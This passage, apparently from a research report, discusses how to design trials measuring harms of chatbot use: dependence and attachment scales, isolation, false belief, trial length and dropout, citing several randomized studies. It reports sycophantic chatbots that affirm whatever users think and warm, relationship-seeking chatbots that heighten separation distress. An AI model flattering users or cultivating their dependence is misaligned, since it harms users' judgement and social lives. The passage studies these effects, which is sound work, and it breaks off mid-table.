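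A trial can avoid part of this problem by measuring attachment and dependence separately. Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, describes two scales it could use. The AI Attachment Scale has 15 questions about emotional closeness, using AI in place of people, and treating AI with moral consideration. The Generative AI Dependency Scale covers preoccupation, withdrawal and negative consequences, and its developers tested it on 1,333 people in six studies. Neither scale has a score above which a person counts as ill.

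Both scales still depend on what people notice and are willing to admit. Someone who talks to a chatbot until dawn may be ashamed to say so, or may not notice how late it gets. People can also overreport dependence, as when a light user reads about AI addiction and wrongly concludes that they have it. Usage records help with both problems, but they cover only the product under study and can't show why somebody used it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) notes that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central way of coping with distress.

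Researchers can also test behavior by making participants choose between access to a product and some other reward, and seeing how much they will give up for access. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of young adults in Bogotá in which, under certain conditions, generative AI tools had a stronger pull than money. This method is a better test of how much people value AI than of dependence, because a student with an essay due tomorrow might sensibly turn down a few dollars to keep access to ChatGPT.

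A planned pause measures something closer to the definition of dependence. Researchers could ask everyone to go two days without the chatbot, check the usage records, and ask about sleep, mood and work each evening. Carla might manage easily, which would suggest that her nightly conversations are a preference. It would be much more worrying if she wanted to stop and couldn't. A short pause can miss dependence if people switch to another chatbot or hold out because they know it will soon be over. It also can't show how they would feel if the conversations ended for good.

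### Measuring isolation

Fang and colleagues used the six-question Lubben Social Network Scale to measure contact with people. It records how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. The scale is good at identifying people with few connections but less suitable for detecting a change over four weeks, because it counts people rather than conversations. A woman who used to phone her sister every day and now phones once a month would give the same answer to the question about contact.

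A contact diary can detect that change. Each evening for a week, participants list the people they talked to for more than a few minutes, whether they met in person, and whether they discussed anything that mattered to them. Recording this the same day reduces memory errors. Keeping the diary is tedious, so most people may tolerate only one week at the beginning of the trial and another at the end. With participants' permission, researchers could check calls and messages against phone records, but these would miss face-to-face conversations.

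To find out whether a chatbot is replacing human contact, researchers have to ask what people use it for as well as how much they use it. Lakhan reports that in the studies behind the AI Attachment Scale, loneliness was linked to using AI in place of human contact but not to attachment overall. That link can't show whether the loneliness or the substitution came first. People may also find it hard to say whether they would have called a friend without the chatbot. An easier question is, "The last time something upset you, whom did you tell first?" If fewer people name a person in the chatbot group than in the control group, the chatbot is the likely reason, because people were assigned to the groups at random.

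Friends and relatives may notice a withdrawal that the participant doesn't notice or doesn't mind. Researchers could ask one of them how often they have been in touch with the participant lately and whether the participant has canceled plans. These reports have their own biases, since participants choose who gives them and a partner who dislikes the chatbot may blame it for unrelated problems. The most isolated people may have nobody to nominate, so a study that excluded them would miss the people it most needed. Researchers should record the lack of a contact as a finding.

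### Measuring false belief

Chatbot research offers few models for measuring changes in belief. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) collected 119 articles for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Seven dealt with delusion or psychosis, and the reviewers describe that work as largely conceptual. In the viewpoint article *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that intensive chatbot use could interact with an existing vulnerability to psychosis. They don't show that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to measure dependence and belief in the same people.

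The simplest measure is a conviction rating. Before the trial, participants write down a few beliefs that matter to them, such as "my partner is manipulating me" or "my business idea will succeed", and rate their certainty from 0 to 100. They rate the same beliefs again at the end. An interviewer can also assess reality testing, the ability to check a belief against the evidence, by asking what else might explain the partner's behavior and what would change the participant's mind. These questions help distinguish a person who is 90% sure but can answer both from one who can't imagine being wrong.

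Greater certainty may be justified. Carla's partner may really be manipulating her, and the chatbot may have helped her see it. A randomized trial can show whether the chatbot made people more certain, but not whether their certainty was justified.

For that, researchers need questions with known answers. Participants could answer a set of factual questions on subjects they have discussed with the chatbot, and say how confident they are in each answer. Then:

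overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of answers correct

Suppose a group starts out 70% confident in its answers and gets 66% right, so its overconfidence is 4 points. Eight weeks later it is 84% confident and gets 68% right, so its overconfidence has risen to 16 points. A test that scored only the answers would have shown a small benefit.

Factual questions reveal little of what people believe about their marriage or a personal mission, and conviction ratings depend on people being willing to disclose such beliefs. Someone who has come to distrust researchers may hide the belief that matters most.

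### Is chatbot dependence a disorder?

Researchers disagree about what a high dependence score means. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) argues against the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". It counts at least four scales for the supposed condition, all modeled on criteria for substance use disorders, and compares the alarm with earlier moral panics about new technology. It argues that a behavior should be called addictive only when there is convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control, among other things. Criteria borrowed from substance use disorders can mislead. For example, thinking about heroin all day is a bad sign, but a programmer may think about ChatGPT all day for work.

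Some scholars object that research on chatbots has strayed from the classic definition of attachment, according to *Human-AI attachment*. Under that definition, people seek out an attachment figure when they are upset, feel distress at separation, and draw from the relationship the confidence to explore the world. The evidence that chatbots give people this confidence is still tentative, as Lakhan notes. Some companion users clearly have a strong bond with their chatbot, though a close attachment is not an illness. In one study described by Harvard D3, a research institute, Replika users rated their companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

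Researchers who think chatbot addiction is real cite users' own accounts. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish users absorbed in fantasy role-play, those emotionally attached to a chatbot companion, and those caught in endless rounds of questions and answers. According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the team compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioral addiction (addiction to an activity such as gambling), including conflict with other parts of life and relapse after trying to stop. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a similar analysis of posts by teenagers who used Character.AI. Diel and colleagues list lost sleep and falling school performance among the consequences that teenage users of Character.AI reported.

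These accounts answer part of the skeptics' objection. They describe failed attempts to stop and damage to daily life, which makes it hard to maintain that nobody loses control of their chatbot use. But the Reddit posts came from people who already called themselves addicted or feared they were, so they can't show how common the problem is. They also can't show that the chatbot caused it. In a study of 3,843 adolescents that Diel and colleagues describe, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. That suggests some young people turn to chatbots to escape distress they already have, though it doesn't rule out that the chatbot harms their sleep, schoolwork or friendships.

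The evidence so far supports taking loss of control seriously without treating it as a new disorder. Vasiliu (2026) likewise reviews the problem in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* without presenting it as an established diagnosis.

Better studies would measure heavy use, attachment and impairment separately. Usage records can establish heavy use. To test for attachment, Lakhan proposes comparing a familiar chatbot persona with an unfamiliar assistant that is equally capable and has the same information about the user. If people still prefer the familiar one, its usefulness can't explain the preference. Some of that preference may reflect ordinary familiarity, which isn't a sign of disorder either. Distress when a company suddenly withdraws a chatbot may also be an expected response, as *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes.

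To show that a disorder exists, researchers would need to find people who repeatedly fail to adjust their use when it conflicts with their own goals, and who suffer lasting distress or impairment as a result. They would have to measure the failure and its consequences separately. If a scale counts lost sleep as a sign of dependence, a link between its scores and poor sleep isn't evidence that dependence causes harm. Lakhan's main test is whether difficulty adjusting use predicts later trouble, such as missed responsibilities, after researchers account for earlier symptoms, attachment and general dependence on AI. If it doesn't, the proposed condition adds little to existing measures.

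### A short set of outcomes

A trial doesn't have to settle that dispute before it measures the harms. It could cover most of them with seven outcomes.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Records the benefit that readers must weigh against any harm |
| Loss of control | A few questions about failed attempts to cut down and interference with sleep, work or relationships | Fondness or usefulness alone can't produce a high score |
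| Attachment | A separate scale, such as the AI Attachment Scale | Keeps a warm bond from counting as harm, and can show whether it comes before loss of control |
| Coping without the chatbot | A two-day pause, checked against usage records | Relies less on people's insight and candor |
| Loneliness and contact | UCLA scale, a week-long diary at the start and end, and a friend's or relative's report where possible | Loneliness can ease while contact with people declines |
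| Certainty | Conviction ratings for personal beliefs, and confidence in answers to factual questions | Picks up unwarranted confidence well short of delusion |
| Adverse events | The same questions for every group at fixed times, with a reviewer who doesn't know the groups judging the likely cause | Can reveal harms that nobody predicted |

Measuring more outcomes also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If the chatbot had no effect on any of the seven outcomes, and they were independent, a trial using the usual 5% threshold would have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁷). Researchers should therefore name their main harm outcome before the trial starts. They should report the others in full even when the differences aren't statistically significant, because a threshold strict enough to prevent most false alarms will also miss some real harms.

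## How long to follow people

A trial that measured all seven outcomes after only a week would record little more than first impressions. People can find a chatbot delightful on the first day and tedious by the end of the month, or they can slowly come to turn to it before anything else. The randomized experiments that best track such changes lasted between two and four weeks. They can't show what a year of use does, but participants in several of them answered questions repeatedly, which gives some idea of whether effects were growing or shrinking when the experiments ended.

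### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that was more or less relationship-seeking, meaning it behaved more or less like someone trying to make friends. The most relationship-seeking chatbots joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed an interest in the user's life. The least relationship-seeking ones were formal and impersonal.

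Every version ran on the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers changed its warmth by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal representation of the conversation. They multiplied the vector by one of five values: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The model was coldest at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was warmest at +1. Instructing the model to be friendly would have been easier, but in their tests users could largely undo such an instruction, though not the steering, by asking for a different style.

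The team also randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings and personal problems or British politics, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. In a separate trial, another 1,506 adults had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether liking and wanting would diverge. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but research on addiction has found cases where they don't, as when a gambler feels compelled to keep playing a machine that has stopped being fun.

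After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people coming to like the cold versions more. A company that chose between the two after one conversation would overestimate how much users prefer the warm version after repeated use.

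Wanting did not fade in the same way. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week," a measure of separation distress. Agreement averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version also rated their chances of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher, after adjustment for their answers at the start. But the feeling of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week.

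Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, a multiplier of +0.5, and people liked the +1 version less. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about +0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

Four weeks with a warm version of the chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connections, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These unusually precise results rule out all but a very small average harm from the chatbot's warmth within a month.

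These results don't rule out a harm that develops slowly. A harm that grew by 0.01 SD a week, like the imaginary one described earlier, would still be inside the interval for emotional health after four weeks. And because the comparison was between warm and cold chatbots, it would miss any harm that both caused equally.

People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). Compared with people who had only one session, the feelings group was about the same and the politics group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the feelings group missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

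### Saying goodbye

At the end of the experiment, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately, for the same pay. Their choice is a useful check on the questionnaires, because it is easier to tick a box about sadness than to stay longer for no extra pay.

After a month of using the chatbot, 44% of people said goodbye, compared with roughly 28% after a single session, which means the odds were twice as high. Among those who had used it for a month, people who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 points against 35.9). Good manners alone don't explain why goodbyes were more common after a month, though they can explain some of them, since many people thank machines.

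The results were less clear when the team compared the warm and cold versions. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A goodbye can evidently mean several things, including a last attempt to get a friendly reply from a chatbot that has been curt for a month.

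Kirk and colleagues also estimated each person's trends in liking and separation distress to find people whose liking and wanting diverged. In 23.0% of people, liking fell while distress rose, which the team treated as a sign of dependency forming. In 45.2% both rose, in 18.1% both fell, and in 13.8% liking rose while distress fell.

They expressed the effect of the chatbot's manner as a number needed to harm:

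number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

The dependency profile was about 4.3 percentage points more common among people who had a warm chatbot than among those who had a cold one, or about one additional person for every 23. The difference between emotional and political conversations was about the same. Among people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, the profile was about nine points more common than among people who had neither, or about one additional person for every 11.

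The combined result deserves attention because a companion app offers both warmth and emotional talk. However, the profile depended only on the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell slightly and whose distress rose slightly counted the same as someone in real trouble. The team also used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase. Under the more usual two-sided test, the result for warmth alone would be right at the 5% threshold, though the combined result would pass easily. Because nobody had to meet the definition of emotional dependence to be counted, the figures are better read as the number of people exposed for one more to show a warning sign.

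### How much of this was due to time?

Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant that the conversations would start again on Monday, but in the fourth week it meant they were over. Distress could have jumped because people faced a bigger loss, without any attachment having built up from week to week.

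The randomized comparison gives only slight support for gradual growth. Distress rose faster with warmer versions, but by week four it had risen less than 4 points more on the 100-point scale with the warmest version than with the coldest, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.045). The average difference of 6 points between warm and cold versions is much firmer evidence, but it shows that a friendly manner makes people sadder to stop, not that this sadness grows with use.

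Researchers could find out what causes the last-week jump by randomly assigning half the participants to lose the chatbot after four weeks and half after twelve. If distress jumps in week four only among those about to lose access, the approaching loss is the cause. If it rises by the same amount in both groups, the month of use is a better explanation.

The comparison between a month of use and a single session has a different weakness, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, although both groups came from the same pool of volunteers. People who sign up for 21 sessions may be more curious about chatbots or more conscientious than people who sign up for one, and either trait could lead to more goodbyes.

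After four weeks, people who had used a warm version rated AI 4.9 points higher on questions about whether it is really conscious and has feelings, although most still thought it wasn't. After a single session, the difference was not significant (0.9 points). The team concluded that repeated conversations are needed to change what people believe about AI in general. But they questioned the four-week group on its last day of use and the single-session group a month after its only conversation. A single session might have shifted beliefs briefly, and the shift might have faded within the month. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question both groups immediately after a conversation and again a month later.

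### Four weeks of ChatGPT

The ChatGPT experiment that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI also lasted four weeks, and all 981 adults in it had a chatbot. The latest version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This weakens the earlier version's finding that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent.

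Heavier use still correlated with worse outcomes, whichever version people had. Because the voices were assigned at random, they provide a small test of whether longer use causes harm. People given the expressive voice used the chatbot for almost two minutes a day longer than people who typed, and did not end up significantly worse off. That difference is far too small to show what happens to people who talk for hours, and a voice may have effects of its own that cancel out those of the extra time. Still, the randomized part of the experiment does not support the claim that longer conversations caused the harm.

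Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whom the same 981 people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The assigned topic affected this outcome, unlike the previous one.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
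|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups already differed at the start by more than chance would normally produce in a randomized trial. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preference for AI, and the contrast in the final column starts from nearly equal figures, so the imbalance probably doesn't fully explain the result. People's preferences changed, but nobody showed that they actually talked less to their friends. Such a change might come before social displacement, and the four main outcomes missed it.

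Some of this change happens quickly. In two further experiments by the same team, people spent five minutes texting with either an AI or another participant about an emotional experience. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This preference may not have lasted. In Kirk's single-session trial, one conversation with a warm chatbot had no significant effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later.

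### Replika or word games

Neither of these month-long trials can show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day with either Replika or word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

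The games make a good comparison because they also involve a daily habit, a screen and typing. But only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.45 SD, so this one could easily have missed an effect half as large, good or bad.

After one week and after two, the Replika group expressed a stronger desire for company and support than the games group, but by day 21 the difference was no longer significant. If the trial had lasted two weeks, the stronger desire would have been its most interesting finding. The chatbot might have left people wanting more contact, or encouraged them to look for some. The difference may also have been a passing reaction to a new activity.

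Guingrich and Graziano also contacted participants again four weeks after the trial. Of those who answered, 22% of the Replika group had used the chatbot again, while 62% of the games group had kept playing. Six of the 65 Replika users were still using it, while 26 of the 65 players were still playing. For most people, three paid weeks with a companion chatbot did not create a habit they couldn't drop.

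This is good evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook the average newcomer. It is weaker evidence about the people critics worry about, who download Replika because they want a companion. The trial gave Replika to people who had signed up for a paid study, and it compared the app with Wordle, which is a demanding comparison because millions of people choose to play Wordle daily. If one user in fifty were at risk of dependence, a group of 78 would contain only one or two of them.

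### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). One group texted a chatbot called Sam, which the team had designed to be a caring friend. Another texted a fellow first-year student they didn't know, the kind of human contact a chatbot might replace. The third wrote a single sentence in a journal.

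Over the two weeks, only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Students felt less negative right after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but Sam did no more than the journal to reduce loneliness, even though its messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did.

The human partners had some advantages. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that each pair had met briefly in person before they began texting. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. At the end, a third of the participants in the human group exchanged contact details, while very few kept talking to Sam. Most of the students weren't especially lonely to begin with and were surrounded by potential friends, so a chatbot might do more for a housebound eighty-year-old.

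Li and colleagues say their experiment does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier, but it does identify a loss that a comparison with a waitlist would miss. If a student would otherwise have spent twenty minutes texting a classmate instead of a chatbot, the student loses something even though the chatbot does no direct damage. Two weeks were enough to detect that difference. Finding out whether people actually replace texting with chatbot use takes longer, and researchers must leave them free to choose.

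### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks, which could make human company seem disappointing. In a three-week trial, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose situations in which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

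People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They were also almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, so a trial that measured only contact would have missed the change.

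Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people significantly more certain of their views, less humble about what they knew, or more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. Three weeks of flattery was evidently not enough to raise most people's confidence, at least by these measures.

The effect on satisfaction was small (0.20 SD), and the team had preregistered the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. It would matter a great deal if the effect grew, since someone who finds friends slightly disappointing at first might stop calling them several months later. The effect could also stay the same size, or disappear as people got used to the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether such effects intensify or level off over months or years.

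People felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots as the weeks went by, which suggests that not all of a chatbot's effects fade with time. The increase was steeper for the sycophantic chatbot, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. In Kirk's trial, however, people felt less understood over time. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to say which pattern is more typical.

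### A harm that begins in month three

All of these trials ended within a month. To see what that could hide, suppose that nobody becomes dependent on a certain chatbot in the first two months. From the third month on, 2% of the users who are still unaffected become dependent each month, and nobody recovers. By the end of month *n*, the share affected is:

share affected = 1 − 0.98ⁿ⁻²  (for *n* of 3 or more)

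| End of month | Share dependent | Number in a group of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 10 |
| 6 | 7.8% | 39 |
| 9 | 13.2% | 66 |
| 12 | 18.3% | 91 |

A four-week trial would find no cases of dependence, no matter how carefully researchers measured it or whether they recruited 500 people or 50,000. The Therabot trial's eight weeks would also be too short.

A three-month trial would include the first cases but would probably not detect them. Suppose 5% of people in any group score above the cutoff on a dependence questionnaire for unrelated reasons, such as misreading a question. With 500 people in each group, the rates at three months would be about 7% and 5%, and the trial would have only about a one in four chance of a statistically significant result. At six months the rates would be about 12% and 5%, and the trial would be almost certain to detect the difference.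 In this example, extending the trial from three months to six improves the chance of detection far more than extending it from one month to three.

No trial has shown that dependence follows this pattern. A delay is plausible because a chatbot takes time to become part of someone's routine. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides a hint of this, as giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts.

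The example's least realistic assumption is that everyone keeps using the chatbot for a year. If only 22% of people carried on, as in the Replika trial, and only they were at risk, then about 4% of the original group, or 20 out of 500 people, would be dependent by month twelve. A four-week trial would still have counted those 20 people as unharmed.

### When the novelty wears off

A short trial can also overstate lasting harm. Someone may talk to a chatbot for an hour a day because it is new, neglect a few friends, and put it aside by the following month. A trial that ended before then would measure that person only during the period of heavy use.

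Suppose a chatbot initially cuts someone's time with friends by 30 minutes a day, and this loss halves every four weeks. At the end of a four-week trial, the loss would be 15 minutes a day. A journalist who multiplied that by 365 would report 91 lost hours a year, but the true total would be about 20 hours, most of them in the first two months. By week 12 the loss would be under four minutes a day, so people alarmed by the four-week result would probably find a longer trial reassuring.

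Two studies give decent evidence that novelty fades. Kirk's participants found the warm versions less engaging as the month went on, and the lift in mood after each conversation also shrank. Guingrich and Graziano describe an older experiment by Croes and Antheunis, in which 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. They liked it less over time, confided in it less, and did not regard it as a friend at the end. Mitsuku was much cruder than today's chatbots, so people may have tired of it faster.

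However, harm may persist even as enjoyment fades. Kirk and colleagues argue that people may keep wanting something they no longer like as much, and people can also rely on something without finding it exciting. In their trial, people assigned to emotional conversations relied on the chatbot more than those assigned to political ones, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (also described by Guingrich and Graziano), people who used chatbots for emotional conversations grew more attached to them but not more dependent. Attachment and reliance can therefore grow within about a month, even if enjoyment falls and dependence doesn't increase.

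Averages also mix people who lose interest with people who don't. If 80 of 100 users lose interest and 20 talk to the chatbot more each month, average use may fall while the problem gets worse for the 20. Many established users stay. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 331 of the 439 Character.AI users who answered a second survey about a year later were still using chatbots. Researchers should report what happens to the people who continue, alongside the average for everyone originally assigned. The people who continue are no longer a random group, so comparing them directly with the control group would bring back reverse causation.

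A trend measured over four weeks does not reliably predict what happens later. In Kirk's trial, the engagement advantage of the warm versions fell from 11 points to 4 over 20 sessions. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, and people would then have found the cold versions more engaging. It could equally have stayed at 4 points for years. Another month of the trial would have done much to show whether the decline was continuing.

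The right length for a trial depends on the harm. A few weeks are enough to find out whether a chatbot's manner makes people sadder to stop using it, or whether texting a person reduces loneliness more than using the chatbot does. For dependence, researchers need measurements well beyond the first month, for instance at three, six and twelve months, and a comparison group that doesn't use the product during the trial. If the differences between the groups have disappeared by month six and hardly anyone still uses the chatbot, there is little reason to continue to month twelve. But if a small group still uses it every night, those people are worth following for longer.

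## Handling dropout

Longer trials lose more participants. If those who leave have fared worse than those who stay, a twelve-month trial can show no more harm than a four-week one, even though the harm has grown.

### Leaving the study and leaving the chatbot

In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) distinguished dropout attrition, in which people stop answering the researchers' questions, from nonusage attrition, in which they stop using the program but may go on answering. The two rates can differ a good deal. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, 39% of the people given ChatMind completed all nine sessions, but 64% filled in the final survey.

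Participants who stop using a chatbot but keep answering the trial's questions still provide data, and the trial can record whether they quit because it upset them. Those who quit out of boredom probably weren't dependent on it. However, nonuse dilutes the average effect. *Attrition Revisited* points out that this makes a trial underestimate what a program could do for people who use it fully. The trial would also underestimate any harm that comes from heavy use.

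Trial participants can also use a program more than people would outside a trial. Eysenbach gives the example of MoodGYM, a self-help website for depression. In a trial where research staff contacted participants, 41 of 182 people completed all five modules, compared with 97 of 19,607 members of the public who found the site themselves. A chatbot trial with daily reminders may likewise lead people to use the chatbot far more than they would have chosen to.

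For programs that most people abandon, Eysenbach proposed a two-stage trial. The program group first uses the program long enough for people who lose interest to quit. Researchers then withdraw access from a random half of the remaining users. This design would suit a study of chatbot dependence because it compares committed users who keep access with those who lose it. But the second stage would miss anyone who quit in the first weeks because the chatbot harmed them, so researchers would still need to follow the original groups.

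People who leave the study altogether are a bigger problem, because nobody knows what happened to them. A trial loses more people this way if it sends its questionnaires through the app, because anyone who deletes the app can no longer answer them.

### How many people leave

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the largest review of dropout from chatbot trials. It pooled 41 randomized trials and counted people as lost if they did not complete the questionnaire at the end of the assigned period. Its figures do not include losses during later follow-up.

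| Length of trial | Trials | Share of chatbot group lost (95% CI) | Odds of leaving, chatbot group against controls (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 weeks | 26 | 18.1% (9.9 to 27.8) | 1.22 (0.99 to 1.50) |
| Over 8 weeks | 15 | 26.6% (20.1 to 33.6) | 1.33 (1.08 to 1.65) |
| All | 41 | 21.8% (16.7 to 27.4) | 1.28 (1.10 to 1.48) |

The paper labels the figures in the last column log odds ratios but compares them with 1, which is the value for no difference on the ordinary scale (on a log scale, it is 0). The figures make sense as ordinary odds ratios. If 20% of a control group left, a ratio of 1.33 would mean that about 25% of the chatbot group did. The abstract says chatbot users were also more likely to leave in short trials, but the interval for those trials includes 1, so they don't settle whether chatbot users were more likely to leave.

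The early Woebot trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues accounts for some of this uncertainty. It lost 31% of the e-book group and only 9% of the chatbot group. When Jabir and colleagues removed it as an outlier, the ratio of chatbot to comparison-group dropout in short trials rose to 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54). The comparison group also seems to matter, since the ratio was 1.52 in short trials with a waitlist and 0.96 in those with an active control. People on a waitlist have a reason to stay in the trial because they have yet to receive the chatbot.

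The difference between short and long trials is less informative than it looks because at least 11 of the 15 longer trials tested Deprexis or a program based on it. Deprexis is a web program that uses simulated dialogue but isn't presented as a chatbot. The search also ended in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 29 of the 41 programs followed prewritten rules.

Newer figures are similar. Gong and colleagues, who searched until February 2026, found average attrition of 22% in trials of CBT chatbots, though many of those chatbots were also rule-based. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of chatbots for adolescents and young adults, more than half of the studies lost over 20% of the chatbot group. Dropout can be high even in a very short trial. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single chatbot session, and 32.7% of participants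 had dropped out seven days later, at similar rates in both groups.

### Who leaves

Dropout can be much higher outside a trial. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed people who had signed up for Clare, a chatbot that users can text or talk to by phone. Of 348 active users, 53 remained in the study at four weeks and 21 at eight. To remain, people had to both keep using Clare and answer the questionnaires, so the 94% loss includes people who stopped doing either one.

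The users who remained were not typical. Users who were more distressed or lonelier at the start used Clare less afterwards, and men made up 48% of the active users but 21% of those remaining at four weeks.

Among the people with complete answers at four weeks, average loneliness had risen slightly, from 6.19 to 6.67 on a scale from 3 to 9. Among the 21 who lasted eight weeks, it had fallen from 5.81 to 5.38. A report on those 21 alone would suggest that Clare's users become less lonely, but it would leave out the other 327. Without a control group, neither change can be attributed to Clare.

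The Clare study's rules also excluded from the analysis anyone who reported suicidal thoughts during follow-up. This apparently made no difference, because the researchers found no such cases. But in a trial meant to detect harm, such a rule would remove the most important results from the analysis.

Dropout is more worrying in a randomized trial from Hong Kong, because the chatbot group lost a larger share of its participants than the control group. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* compared ten rule-based chatbots with a waitlist. By the last follow-up, 38 of 140 people in the chatbot group (27%) had dropped out, compared with 13 of 145 on the waitlist (9%). Across both groups, people who dropped out had started with more depression (9.6 against 7.0 on the PHQ-9) and more anxiety than those who stayed.

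The trial had no exit survey, so nobody knows why people dropped out. The chatbots may have made some of them feel worse. It is at least as likely that depressed people found ten consecutive days of exercises too much, while the waitlist group had no exercises to do. The trial reported no serious adverse events, but that is weak evidence about the 38 people who had stopped answering.

### How dropout can hide a harm, or inflate it

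Suppose a year-long trial assigns 200 people to a chatbot and 200 to a control group, and the chatbot doubles the rate of some harm from 5% to 10%. In the chatbot group, 18% of unharmed users drop out, but half of harmed users do, perhaps because they want nothing more to do with the chatbot. In the control group, 15% of both harmed and unharmed participants drop out. Ignoring chance variation, the results would be as follows.

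| | Chatbot group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed at the start of the count | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Harmed people who leave | 10 | 1.5 |
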